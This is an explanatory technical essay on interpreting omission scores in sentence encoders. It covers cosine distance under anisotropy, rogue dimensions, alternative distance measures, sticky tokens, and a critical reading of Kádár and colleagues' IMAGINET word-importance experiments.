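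*MDERank* (2021), a method for finding a document's key phrases, represents the document by the highest value in each dimension across BERT's token vectors. It replaces every occurrence of a phrase with mask tokens and ranks phrases by how far the cosine similarity to the original document falls. If the other token vectors stayed fixed, a phrase that supplied none of these highest values would score zero, however long its own vectors were.

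### The missing word and its neighbours

With averaging, a deletion has two effects. Let m be the average of the n token vectors in the full sentence and v the vector of the deleted word, and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. Then

new average − old average = (m − v) / (n − 1) + average shift of the remaining vectors

The part containing v is the effect of removing the word's own vector from the average. The average shift is the effect on the other words' vectors, which the encoder recomputes without the deleted word. With fixed word vectors, this shift is zero.

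The two effects can cancel, so a low score can result from two larger changes in opposite directions. Take three words with the invented vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 2). If the first word is deleted and the other two vectors stay the same, they add up to (1, 2) and the omission score is 0.051. If the encoder instead recomputes those two vectors as (0.4, 1) and (1.2, 1), they add up to (1.6, 2) and the score is only 0.006.

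A researcher can measure the effect of the deleted word's own vector by encoding only the full sentence and comparing the average of its token vectors with and without that word's vector. If the resulting scores are nearly the same as the omission scores, re-encoding the shortened sentence has added little. Barančíková and Bojar's *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces* (2019) compares sentences that differ by a small edit, representing each sentence as the average of its token vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model. They warn that the differences between these averages may simply reflect the vectors of the words that changed.

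Deleting a word removes its vector from an average of word vectors, and that vector also contains information from the context. Comparing the classification token's vector avoids this part of the problem, because the token is present in both versions of the sentence.

### The score when word vectors simply add up

The simplest encoder gives every word a fixed vector and adds the vectors. Its omission scores can be calculated exactly, and they show what the cosine distance responds to. Averaging the vectors would give the same scores, because the average points in the same direction as the sum.

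Let s be the sentence vector and |s| its length. Split the deleted word's vector into a component of length b at right angles to s and a component a along s, which is negative if the word points against the sentence. Taking the word away leaves |s| − a along the old direction and b across it. As long as a is smaller than |s|, the angle θ between the old and new sentence vectors satisfies

tan θ = b / (|s| − a)

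and the omission score is 1 − cos θ.

A word whose vector points in exactly the same direction as the sentence vector has b = 0 and scores zero, because deleting it shortens the sentence vector without turning it. In a sentence about dogs, "dog" could score low because the other words already point the same way. The score measures how far the word turns the sentence vector away from the direction of the other words, so a word can be typical of the sentence and still score low.

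A word that points partly against the sentence vector can also score lower than one that points partly along it. If |s| = 4 and b = 1, the score is 0.051 when a = 1 but 0.019 when a = −1. Removing the opposing word makes the remaining vector longer, so the same sideways change turns it less.

For small angles the score is roughly b² / (2(|s| − a)²). Because b is squared, a word with twice the sideways component of another and the same a scores about four times as high. Omission scores therefore exaggerate differences between words compared with the angle itself.

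#### Five words and twenty words

Now suppose that a sentence has n words whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. No word is special. The sentence vector has length √n, and each word has a = 1/√n and b = √(1 − 1/n), so tan θ = 1/√(n − 1) and

omission score = 1 − √(1 − 1/n)

The distance is 0.106 for a five-word sentence and 0.025 for a twenty-word sentence. Words in the longer sentence score about a quarter as much only because the sentence has more words.

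Real word vectors often have a large component in common. If each of the five vectors gains a component of length 3 in one shared direction, at right angles to all the original vectors, the differences between the word vectors stay the same. The full sentence vector then has a length of √230, the shortened one √148, and their dot product is 184. The cosine is 184/√(230 × 148) = 0.9973, so the score falls from 0.106 to 0.0027.

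| Words in the sentence | Score without the shared component | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.00015 |

The shared component also strengthens the effect of length. As sentence length increases from five to twenty words, the score falls by a factor of about 19 with the shared component and about 4 without it. When the shared component is large, the score is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the sentence's length.

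### Comparing sentences, layers and models

A score of 0.03 can therefore be low in a five-word sentence and high in a twenty-word sentence. Comparing words within one sentence avoids this problem, but averaging over a word class doesn't, because the average mixes sentences of different lengths. If proper names occur mostly in long sentences, their average score will be lower for that reason alone. A researcher can rank the words within each sentence before averaging, or divide each score by the sentence's mean score. Both make the scores relative, so one very influential word lowers the values of all the others. Real encoders do more than add up fixed vectors, so it helps to plot their scores against sentence length before choosing a correction.

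Masking a word instead of deleting it doesn't solve the problem of document length. *MDERank* argues that masking makes the similarity between the original and the masked document more reliable because it keeps the two the same length. But different documents still vary in length, and one phrase makes up a smaller share of a long document than of a short one.

This is not a serious problem for *MDERank* because it only ranks phrases within the same document. Its results suggest that such rankings remain useful in very long texts. The evaluation used six collections and a measure that combines the share of the top 15 phrases that are correct with the share of all correct phrases that appear in the top 15. On Krapivin and NUS, two collections of scientific papers that average about 8,500 and 7,700 words, *MDERank* scored 12.6 and 18.0. SIFRank, the best earlier method on average, compares each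 phrase's vector with the document's vector and scored only 3.0 and 5.9. On shorter texts the advantage mostly disappeared, and SIFRank was clearly better on a collection of news articles.

Comparing encoders is harder, since one may have a much larger shared component than another. Kádár and colleagues compared their image-predicting and word-predicting pathways by taking the log of the ratio between each word's two omission scores. This removes any effect of sentence length that is equally strong in both pathways. However, if one pathway gives lower scores throughout, all the log ratios shift in the same direction. The order of the word classes is then more informative than whether a class lies above or below zero.

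The same caution applies to comparing layers of one model. In XLNet, a transformer language model, the average cosine similarity between random tokens is 0.887 in layer 10 and 0.981 in layer 11, so the average cosine distance falls from 0.113 to 0.019, about a sixth of its value. Omission scores might fall with it even if deleting a word disturbed both layers equally.

One way to put the scores on a common scale is to divide them by the average distance between unrelated sentences in the same layer of the same encoder. An omission score of 0.002 is half the average distance if unrelated sentences have an average similarity of 0.996, but only 1/400 of it if their average similarity is 0.2.

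### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The XLNet figures come from Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, who investigated why the vectors of transformer language models are so similar to each other. They took their measure of anisotropy from a 2019 paper by Ethayarajh: the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. A cosine is a sum over dimensions, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes:

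contribution of dimension i = (uᵢ × vᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributed to the similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. A few dimensions accounted for most of the similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. They call these rogue dimensions and conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space.

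A dimension can dominate in two different ways. If its value is large but nearly the same for all tokens, it pushes every cosine towards 1, like the shared component in the example with five words. The differences that remain still come from the other dimensions. If its value varies a lot, it also determines which vectors count as similar. To find out whether this happens, the researchers removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and measured how much of the variation in the original cosine similarities the new ones could explain:

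| Vectors | Explained after removing one dimension | Explained after removing three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, last layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |
| Word2vec (one fixed vector per word) | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe (one fixed vector per word) | 99% | 95% |

In the transformers, one to three of 768 dimensions largely determine which tokens are similar. Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate the cosine had very little effect on the predictions. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions. An omission score from a layer with such a mismatch could therefore mostly reflect dimensions that barely affect the model's predictions.

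Many of the rogue dimensions respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position have an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. This could distort deletion scores at the edges of a sentence. Removing the full stop would take an extreme value out of the average. Removing the first word would move the second word into first position, where its vector would take on the pattern typical of that position. One extreme vector would then largely replace another, which could give the first word a low score for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

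#### Which encoders have the problem

These findings concern single tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) studied whole sentences, using 19 encoders, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets. Parupudi measured how well each similarity measure's ordering of sentence pairs matched human labels, and related the results to the share of the total variance in the most variable dimension. He called an encoder crowded if this share was above 1%, as it was for nine of the 19.

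GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and an average similarity of 0.996 between random sentences. Most encoders trained specifically for sentence similarity were well spread, but E5-Mistral was crowded despite such training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it. Anyone computing omission scores should therefore measure the variance of the encoder they use.

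Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the crowded encoders, the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage of other measures over the cosine, which suggests that the dominant directions caused that advantage. In the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation slightly, by 0.014 on average, because these directions contained useful information.

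### Centring, standardising and ranking

Several corrections for dominant dimensions are easy to apply:

- Centring subtracts the average vector of a large set of texts.
- Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation.
- "All-but-the-top" subtracts the average and removes the few directions with the most variance.
- Ranking replaces the values in each vector by their ranks, so that an extreme value is only the highest rank.

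Timkey and van Schijndel tested all four by comparing the similarity of word vectors with human ratings in four datasets. Standardising worked best, improving the match in all layers except the early ones of BERT. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising. Centring helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much that subtracting an average is not enough. Removing the top directions did little for the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

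For omission scores, a researcher should estimate the average and the standard deviations from intact sentences and apply the same values to the full and the shortened sentence. The effect of centring also depends on the pooling method. In the example with five words and a shared component, averaged vectors contain that component with length 3 both before and after the deletion, so centring removes it from both and the score returns to 0.106. Summed vectors contain it with length 15 before the deletion and 12 after. Subtracting 15 from both leaves a difference of 3 that does not depend on which word was deleted, and the score rises to 0.50.

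Centring also measures angles from the average sentence instead of from zero. A sentence close to the average then has a very short vector, which a small change can turn a long way. Ordinary sentences would therefore get higher omission scores than unusual ones, so a researcher should check whether the length of the centred vector explains the result.

### Whether the angle means anything

Removing dominant dimensions makes sense only if the sizes of the remaining ones are meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that they are not always meaningful. They studied recommender systems that give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Multiplying one dimension by 10 in all item vectors and dividing it by 10 in all user vectors changes the cosine similarities between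 items, even though every prediction stays the same.

Some training methods penalise only the combined effect of the user and item vectors, so any choice of this scaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues prove that in one of these solutions, the cosine similarity between any two different items is exactly zero. Other training methods penalise the two sets of vectors separately and produce a unique scaling, but not necessarily the best one for measuring similarity.

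An omission score can change in the same way. Suppose the full sentence has the vector (1, 1), the shortened one has (1, 0), and the network does nothing with these vectors except multiply them by a matrix of weights. The omission score is 0.29. If we divide the second dimension by 10 and multiply the corresponding weights by 10, the network's output stays the same for every sentence, but the vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), and the score falls to 0.005.

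The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. A deep network usually has less freedom than the example suggests. In a GRU, for instance, the hidden state also feeds back into the gates, so its dimensions can't be rescaled without other adjustments. The image-predicting network of Kádár and colleagues is still fairly close to the example, because it multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to predict an image vector, and training minimises the cosine distance between the predicted and actual image vectors. Training therefore controls the angles between image vectors directly, and those between hidden states only indirectly. Computing the omission score from the predicted image vectors as well would show whether this makes a difference.

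Steck and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training the model with cosine similarity. Developers of sentence encoders often do this already. Training then depends directly on the angle between sentence vectors, which is a good reason to trust omission scores from such an encoder more than scores from a plain language model. However, the training usually compares intact texts, so it doesn't establish what the angle means for a sentence with a missing word.

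Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the cosine between BERT vectors understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. This was true even for the same word in different contexts and after they controlled for words with several meanings. Function words are the most frequent words, so a difference between function words and content words could partly be due to frequency. Zhou and colleagues compared single words, and it is unclear how far the effect carries over to sentence vectors.

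### Euclidean, Manhattan and rank distances

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, so it depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If an encoder adds up fixed word vectors, the distance between the full and the shortened sentence is the length of the deleted word's vector, so the word gets the same score in every sentence. If the encoder averages them instead, the distance is |m − v| / (n − 1), where m is the average of the full sentence's n word vectors and v is the deleted word's vector. The score then depends on how much the word differs from the average of its sentence.

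In the five-word example, this distance is 0.22 with or without the shared component, because the component is in both m and v and cancels out. Unlike the cosine, then, the Euclidean distance between averages is not affected by a large constant component. Dimensions that vary a lot still affect it, and Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance as for the cosine. The distance also falls as sentences get longer, to 0.05 for twenty words. If a researcher first scales both vectors to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank all words identically.

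Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences in all dimensions without squaring them. If a deletion changes one dimension by 10 and a hundred others by 1 each, the single large change makes up half of the squared Euclidean distance but only 9% of the Manhattan distance. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, chose Manhattan distance for this reason. Their method splits the output of a transformer's attention block into one vector per input token, without deleting any tokens, and gives a token more credit the closer its vector lies to the output.

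In Parupudi's comparison, the benefit of such measures depended on the encoder. These are the average differences from the cosine in rank correlation with the labels for the crowded encoders:

| Measure | Difference from the cosine |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two vectors | +0.053 |
| Manhattan distance | +0.028 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 |
| Dot product, average over all encoders | −0.082 |

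For the well-spread encoders, even the best alternative improved on the cosine by only 0.001 on average. The alternatives' advantages in the crowded encoders barely changed when Parupudi scaled all vectors to length 1, so they don't come from vector length, which the cosine discards.

This comparison used pairs of different sentences, whereas an omission score compares a sentence with a shortened version of itself. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which introduced value zeroing, provides evidence closer to that case. Its appendix repeats the grammatical agreement experiment using Euclidean distance, a rank-based distance and normalised vectors. In all versions, the scores singled out the decisive word in the same pattern across BERT's layers. The researchers suggest that the choice of measure matters less because they compare each token with an altered version of itself, not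 with other tokens.

The explanation is plausible and gives some reason to expect omission scores to be similarly robust. But value zeroing keeps all the words in place, while deleting a word changes the positions of later words, and rogue dimensions can be very sensitive to position. The appendix also shows only average patterns for words that matter a great deal for grammar. Small differences between, say, prepositions and determiners could depend more on the distance measure. Since the sentence vectors are already available, computing several distances takes little extra work, and a conclusion that holds for only one of them is suspect.

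### Tokens that distort similarity

Some distortions come from individual tokens. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined "sticky tokens". Inserting one of these repeatedly into a sentence pulls its similarity to another sentence towards a value typical of the model. In the base version of the encoder Sentence-T5, adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times pulls similarities towards about 0.8, whatever the sentences are about. Adding "and" has much less effect.

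Chen and colleagues searched the vocabularies of 40 encoders and found 868 sticky tokens. Many are special tokens, punctuation marks or fragments of words, but some are ordinary English words, such as "carpet" and "human" in one version of the encoder E5. Inserting sticky tokens more than halved the accuracy of some encoders in a test of document search. They also found that sticky tokens disrupt attention and overshadow the rest of the text.

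A sticky token could raise its own omission score and lower those of the other words. Deleting it might move the sentence vector a long way, while deleting any other word would change little as long as the sticky token is there. However, Chen and colleagues inserted each token several times, and a single occurrence may have much less effect. If an unremarkable word gets a surprisingly high score, deleting it from a few unrelated sentences is a useful check. Similarly high scores in all of them would suggest that the token itself is responsible, rather than its role in the sentence.

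### Size and direction of the change

A distance measures only the size of a change, so two words can have the same omission score even if deleting them moves the sentence vector in unrelated directions. A distance is also symmetric, so changing "man" to "woman" gives the same value as changing "woman" to "man".

The discarded direction contains information about the kind of change, as Barančíková and Bojar found. From two collections of sentence pairs, they took about 4,200 pairs that differ by a small edit, such as replacing "man" with "woman" or adding "sad". There were 60 types of edit with at least 20 pairs each. For every pair, they subtracted one sentence vector from the other. They then sorted the differences into groups with a clustering algorithm, which had no information about the edits, and compared the groups with the true types. On their scale, 1 means perfect agreement and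 0 means chance:

| Encoder | Sentence vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, version 1 | maximum in each dimension | 0.58 |
| ELMo | average | 0.55 |
| LASER | maximum in each dimension | 0.48 |
| BERT | classification token | 0.33 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, averaging version | network applied to an average | 0.21 |

Adding, multiplying or dividing the two vectors gave agreement close to zero, so the information lies in their difference. Barančíková and Bojar acknowledge that the result for ELMo may largely reflect the vectors of the changed words. That explains the BERT result less well, because there they used the classification token instead of an average of word vectors. Agreement for BERT was lower but still clear, which suggests that similar edits also have similar effects through attention.

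When they removed the noisiest types of edit and let the algorithm choose the number of groups for ELMo, it produced nine. Replacing a male word with a female one fell mostly into one group and the reverse into another, a distinction that a distance cannot make. Some types of edit could not be separated. Deleting "white" moved the vector in much the same direction as deleting "black", and deleting "two" was similar to deleting "three". Changes in word order and punctuation produced no compact groups.

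The pairs with deleted colours and numbers show that keeping the difference vector could add information to omission scores. A researcher could test whether deleting determiners moves sentence vectors in one consistent direction and deleting adjectives moves them in another. Two word classes with equal average scores might have quite different effects. The researcher could also compare the direction of each deletion with the direction of other edits that make a sentence ungrammatical, such as swapping two words, to separate the loss of a word from the damage to the grammar. Word-order changes group only weakly in ELMo, which suggests that this comparison would not work equally well with every encoder.

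## Which words mattered in the first experiments: an image-predicting network and language models

Kádár and colleagues used omission scores to compare networks that had processed the same sentences but learned different tasks. In their 2017 article, two networks learned to predict a photograph from its caption, and two learned to predict the caption's next word. If the two pairs depend on different words, the task is a likely reason. The article adds a fourth network to those in the 2016 preprint and uses a different program to label the grammar. Some of its results differ from the preprint's.

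### Four networks and their captions

| Network | What it predicts | How it combines words | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISUAL | the image, after the last word | GRU | shared with TEXTUAL |
| TEXTUAL | the next word, after every word | GRU | shared with VISUAL |
| LM | the next word, after every word | GRU | its own |
| SUM | the image, from the whole caption | adds up the word vectors | its own |

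VISUAL and TEXTUAL are the two pathways of one network, IMAGINET, which Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015) had introduced in *Learning language through pictures* as a model of learning language from described scenes. VISUAL is trained to predict a vector from one of the last layers of an image classifier, rather than pixels. It receives this target only at the end of the caption, so its final state has to contain everything in the caption that helps to predict the image.

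Training combines the errors of the two pathways:

total loss = 0.1 × word loss + 0.9 × image loss

The word loss is the average of −log p over the caption, where p is the probability that TEXTUAL gives to the correct next word. The image loss is the cosine distance between the predicted and the actual image vector. A cosine distance is at most 2, while −log p is 4.6 for a word with a probability of 1%, so the weights don't mean that the images had nine times as much influence.

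LM does the same task as TEXTUAL but without images. SUM does the same task as VISUAL but ignores word order, so it gives "a man on a horse" and "a horse on a man" the same vector. SUM is a useful control because any pattern that also appears in it can arise without word order.

The captions come from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. Kádár and colleagues trained the networks on part of the collection and computed omission scores for the captions of 5,000 other photographs. These captions average roughly ten words.

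Chrupała and colleagues found direct evidence that the image pathway uses word order. They gave IMAGINET captions with the words in random order and checked whether the correct photograph was among the five best matches. Both the network and a version trained only on images did substantially worse than with the original captions. In one example, the caption describes "a variety of kitchen utensils" hanging from a board. The images retrieved for the original matched a caption about utensils, while those retrieved for a scrambled version starting with "kitchen" matched a caption about a kitchen. Scrambled captions are unlike anything in the training data, so the lost word order may not explain the whole drop.

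### A baby on a bed

The article illustrates the score with the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In VISUAL, the scores are high for "baby" and "bed", somewhat raised for "laptop", and low for the other words. TEXTUAL's scores are more even. LM's scores peak at the same words as TEXTUAL's but vary more.

Kádár and colleagues then tested how deleting "baby" changes VISUAL's prediction. They computed the predicted image vector and found the closest of the 5,000 photographs by cosine distance. The closest photograph showed a baby sitting on a bed with a laptop when they used the full caption, and a man lying on a bed when they removed "baby". In the preprint's second example, deleting "pizza" changes the result from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes.

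These examples connect movement of the hidden state with a change in the network's output, but in both, the deleted word has the highest score. A stronger test would also delete low-scoring words and check how often the retrieved photograph stays the same, because with 5,000 photographs to choose from, even a small movement of the predicted vector could change which one ranks first.

### Nouns, verbs and function words

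To compare word classes, the researchers used the parser in the spaCy software package to label every word with its part of speech and grammatical role. They then plotted the distribution of omission scores for each label that occurs at least 1,250 times.

In VISUAL, nouns score highest, then adjectives, then verbs. Function words and several verb forms score low. The differences are smaller in TEXTUAL, where deleting almost any kind of word has some effect. LM's scores are also fairly even across word classes, but higher overall than TEXTUAL's.

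Kádár and colleagues expected high scores for all content words because they thought predicting an image would require general language understanding. Verbs did not score high, and the researchers conclude that image prediction is not an ideal task for learning them. This may be because of the image vectors VISUAL learns to predict, which come from a classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet labels name a single concept per picture, such as a breed of dog, so the vectors probably contain more information about which objects are present than about what they are doing. If sitting and standing babies have similar image vectors, VISUAL gains little from distinguishing "sits" from "stands".

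The label for present-tense verbs covers both "sits" and the auxiliary "is", so a low average importance for that label partly reflects function words.

Verbs mattered more in an earlier analysis of IMAGINET, *Lingusitic Analysis of multi-modal Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2015). It measured how much closer each word in a caption brought VISUAL's hidden state to its final state, without deleting any words. If the cosine distance to the final state is 0.6 before "baby" and 0.4 after it, "baby" scores 0.2. Nouns, adjectives, verbs and prepositions contributed most by this measure, and determiners and conjunctions least.

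The two measures can disagree because a word may move the network's state a long way at its own step, even if later words would have moved the state to nearly the same place without it. Such a word has a high distance reduction but a low omission score. The 2015 network was also trained with squared error instead of cosine distance, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

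The 2015 analysis included a second measure, the average value of the update gate z, which was low for nouns in most roles and for adjectives. Kádár and colleagues took a low value to mean that the network retains the word. But in the GRU equation in *Learning language through pictures*, a low z means that the word changes the network's state only a little. Some GRUs use the opposite convention. Unless IMAGINET's code did too, the gate values contradict the distance measure.

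### What the log ratios compare

To compare the two pathways directly, the 2017 article uses the log of each word's VISUAL score divided by its TEXTUAL score, so a positive value means a higher score in VISUAL. (The caption of the plot names the ratio the other way round, but the discussion follows this definition.)

| | Relatively higher in VISUAL | Relatively higher in TEXTUAL |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | adjectives, nouns, numerals, past participles | determiners, pronouns, prepositions, present-tense verbs |
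| Grammatical role | adjectival modifier, subject, root, compound, direct object, numeral modifier | determiner, preposition, auxiliary, coordinating conjunction, possessive, adverbial modifier, verb particle, relative clause |

It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that determiners matter more than nouns in TEXTUAL. Suppose the average scores were as follows:

| | Noun | Determiner |
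|---|---|---|
| VISUAL | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| TEXTUAL | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 3 | 0.2 |
| Log ratio | 1.10 | −1.61 |

In these invented numbers, determiners score much higher in TEXTUAL than in VISUAL, but a noun still scores twice as high as a determiner in TEXTUAL. The log ratio for determiners is negative mainly because they score so low in VISUAL. The log ratio also doesn't show how large the scores are, since 0.002 against 0.004 gives the same value as 0.2 against 0.4.

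The same comparison between LM and TEXTUAL gives log ratios in a narrow range, so the two networks depend on similar word classes. TEXTUAL leans slightly towards content words and LM towards function words. Kádár and colleagues suggest that VISUAL may cause this difference through the word vectors it shares with TEXTUAL. This is plausible because LM is trained on the same task and captions as TEXTUAL, but without images.

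The comparison between VISUAL and TEXTUAL is good evidence that the task affects the scores, because the two pathways have the same design, captions and word vectors. The preprint lists objects of prepositions and conjuncts (the second and later items in a list joined by "and") among VISUAL's preferred roles, but the published article does not. The parser also changed between the two versions, and the minimum number of occurrences per label rose from 500 to 1,250. The overall contrast between nouns and function words survived these changes, so it is more reliable than the position of any single role.

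### Predicting the score from word, position and role

Averages by grammatical role don't establish that a network responds to the role. Subjects are usually nouns, and VISUAL may simply respond strongly to certain nouns wherever they occur. To separate these explanations, Kádár and colleagues predicted the omission scores with four linear regressions:

1. The first uses only the word itself, so it predicts the same score for every occurrence of "baby".
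2. The second adds the word's position and allows its effect to differ from word to word. The positions are first, second, third, middle, third from last, second from last and last.
3. The third adds the grammatical role instead of the position, so it can predict one score for "baby" as a subject and another for "baby" as an object.
4. The fourth uses the word, its position and its role.

The researchers fitted the regressions on 100,000 words, with a penalty on large coefficients, and tested them on the remaining 160,000 or so. They report the proportion of variance explained:

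R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean score)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over predicting the mean every time.

| Network | Word | Word and position | Word and role | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISUAL | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| TEXTUAL | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| LM | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
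| SUM | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |

The word alone explains about half the variance in VISUAL but little more than a third in the two language models. Position adds 0.339 in TEXTUAL and only 0.016 in VISUAL. In VISUAL, role adds 0.025, and the article takes this larger increase as a hint that syntactic structure matters beyond linear order. In *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations*, Kádár (2019) later describes the two increases as similar.

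The article's main claim about grammar rests on the difference in R² between the second and fourth regressions. In VISUAL, R² rises from 0.506 to 0.523 when grammatical function is added to word and position. Kádár and colleagues call this increase sizeable and conclude that VISUAL's scores depend on grammatical function even after controlling for word and position. The table below compares the increase across the networks. Its last column shows the increase as a share of the variance that word and position left unexplained.

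| Network | Gain from role, added to word | Gain from role, added to word and position | Second gain as a share of unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISUAL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 3.4% |
| TEXTUAL | 0.087 | 0.012 | 4.0% |
| LM | 0.057 | 0.015 | 3.6% |
| SUM | 0.016 | 0.009 | 2.7% |

VISUAL has the largest absolute gain, but it exceeds LM's by only 0.002. As a share of the unexplained variance, VISUAL's gain is smaller than that of either language model. It reduces the typical prediction error by less than 2%, while adding position reduces TEXTUAL's by about 32%.

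SUM is a bigger problem for the claim. Its sentence vector is the same in any word order, so it cannot represent which word is the subject and which is the object. Yet including a word's grammatical role still improves the prediction of SUM's scores by 0.009, about half of VISUAL's gain. Kádár and colleagues attribute SUM's small increases to words in the test data that were missing from the data used to fit the regressions. The role may also help because it carries information about the rest of the caption. For example, a conjunct always has at least one partner in the sentence and tends to occur in longer captions. Because SUM adds up word vectors, a word's score depends on the other words and on sentence length, and none of the regressions includes either.

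Position could also explain part of the gain. In a ten-word caption, the "middle" category covers the fourth to the seventh word, and a role such as direct object may help the regression only by indicating where in that range a word falls. A more convincing test would include the word's exact position, the caption's length and the number of other nouns in it, and check whether the role still adds more in VISUAL than in SUM.

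Kádár and colleagues also note that the full regression explains less variance in VISUAL (0.523) than in any other network, and suggest that VISUAL may encode further structural features. But the regression leaves a third of the variance unexplained even in SUM, which encodes no structure, so unexplained variance alone is weak evidence of syntax.

### The same noun as subject and as conjunct

The researchers ranked all words that occur at least 100 times by how much the word's grammatical role improved the prediction of its scores in VISUAL. They plotted seven of the top-ranked words: "baby", "bananas", "clock", "dog", "laptop", "motorcycle" and "zebra". All seven have high scores as the subject or root and low scores as a conjunct. The root of a caption is often a noun, because many captions are phrases like "a black dog on a beach" with no main verb.

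The article suggests this is because a conjunct shares its contribution with the first item, which is often more important. In "A cow and its baby eating grass", the cow comes first, and the caption still describes an animal eating grass if "baby" is deleted. Deleting "baby" from "a baby sits on a bed" removes the only person in the scene.

This shows that VISUAL's score for a word can change from one caption to another. The change may not come from recognising subjects and conjuncts, since the two captions also differ in length, the position of "baby" and the other things they mention. The same plot for SUM would help to separate these effects. The choice of words also limits the conclusion, because the ranking selected those for which the role makes the largest difference.

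Nouns that modify another noun usually score low, like "clock" in "a clock tower", but the preprint gives two exceptions. "Water" scores high because, Kádár and colleagues explain, it often changes the picture completely, as in "water balloon" or "water skiing". "Zebra" also scores high, but the parser often mistook it for a modifier in phrases like "zebra browsing", where it is really the subject. The omission score fitted the correct analysis better than the parser's label did. Wrong labels like this may account for some of the variation the regressions couldn't explain.

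### Late words in language models, early words in captions

In both language models, words near the end of the caption have higher scores than earlier ones, even after controlling for the word and its role. This fits the way a GRU overwrites part of its state at every word. If the update gate z were 0.3 at every step, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the old state would be carried over directly after five more words. A network can preserve early information by keeping z low or by copying it into the candidate state, but it learns to do so only if this reduces the loss. The last few words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

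The choice of vector strengthens this effect. VISUAL learned to predict an image from its end-of-sentence state, which is also the vector that the omission score compares. A language model has no next word to predict at that point, so training does little or nothing to make that state summarize the caption. The study therefore compares a vector trained to represent the sentence with one that is largely a by-product of predicting words. Deleting an early word may have changed several of TEXTUAL's predictions without changing the final state much.

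Recency also affects TEXTUAL's averages for word classes. If prepositions tend to occur later than subjects, they'll score higher for that reason alone. The plots by part of speech don't correct for this. Comparing determiners and nouns at the same distance from the end would show how much of TEXTUAL's even distribution is due to position.

In VISUAL, by contrast, words at the beginning of the caption score higher. Kádár and colleagues explain this by the order of information in English, where a sentence usually starts with its topic, what it is about, and continues with a comment on it. In conversation the comment often matters more because it contains the new information. But a caption has no preceding text, and its topic is usually the main object in the picture, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah". It therefore helps VISUAL to give more weight to the first words.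 The last word also has a fairly high coefficient, which the researchers attribute to recency.

The regression cannot establish that VISUAL identifies topics, because giving extra weight to whatever comes first would produce the same coefficients. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, 2025) separates position from content more directly, using newer encoders. It studies CLIP and related models, which learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Wu and Albreiki divided long captions into six segments, kept one segment and moved it through all six positions, filling the other positions with padding tokens. They then measured how often the correct image came first in a search.

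Every segment worked best at the beginning, wherever it had stood in the original caption. For Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, accuracy with the first segment fell from 58% to 28% when the segment was moved from the beginning to the end. When Wu and Albreiki trained the model on captions with their sentences in random order, accuracy still fell, but only from 58% to 38%. So the usual order of information in captions seems to cause only part of the bias. On short COCO captions, the kind that IMAGINET learned from, a standard CLIP model also favoured early positions, though less strongly. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, so VISUAL's preference may have other causes, but the result makes a purely positional effect a serious alternative to topic detection as an explanation.

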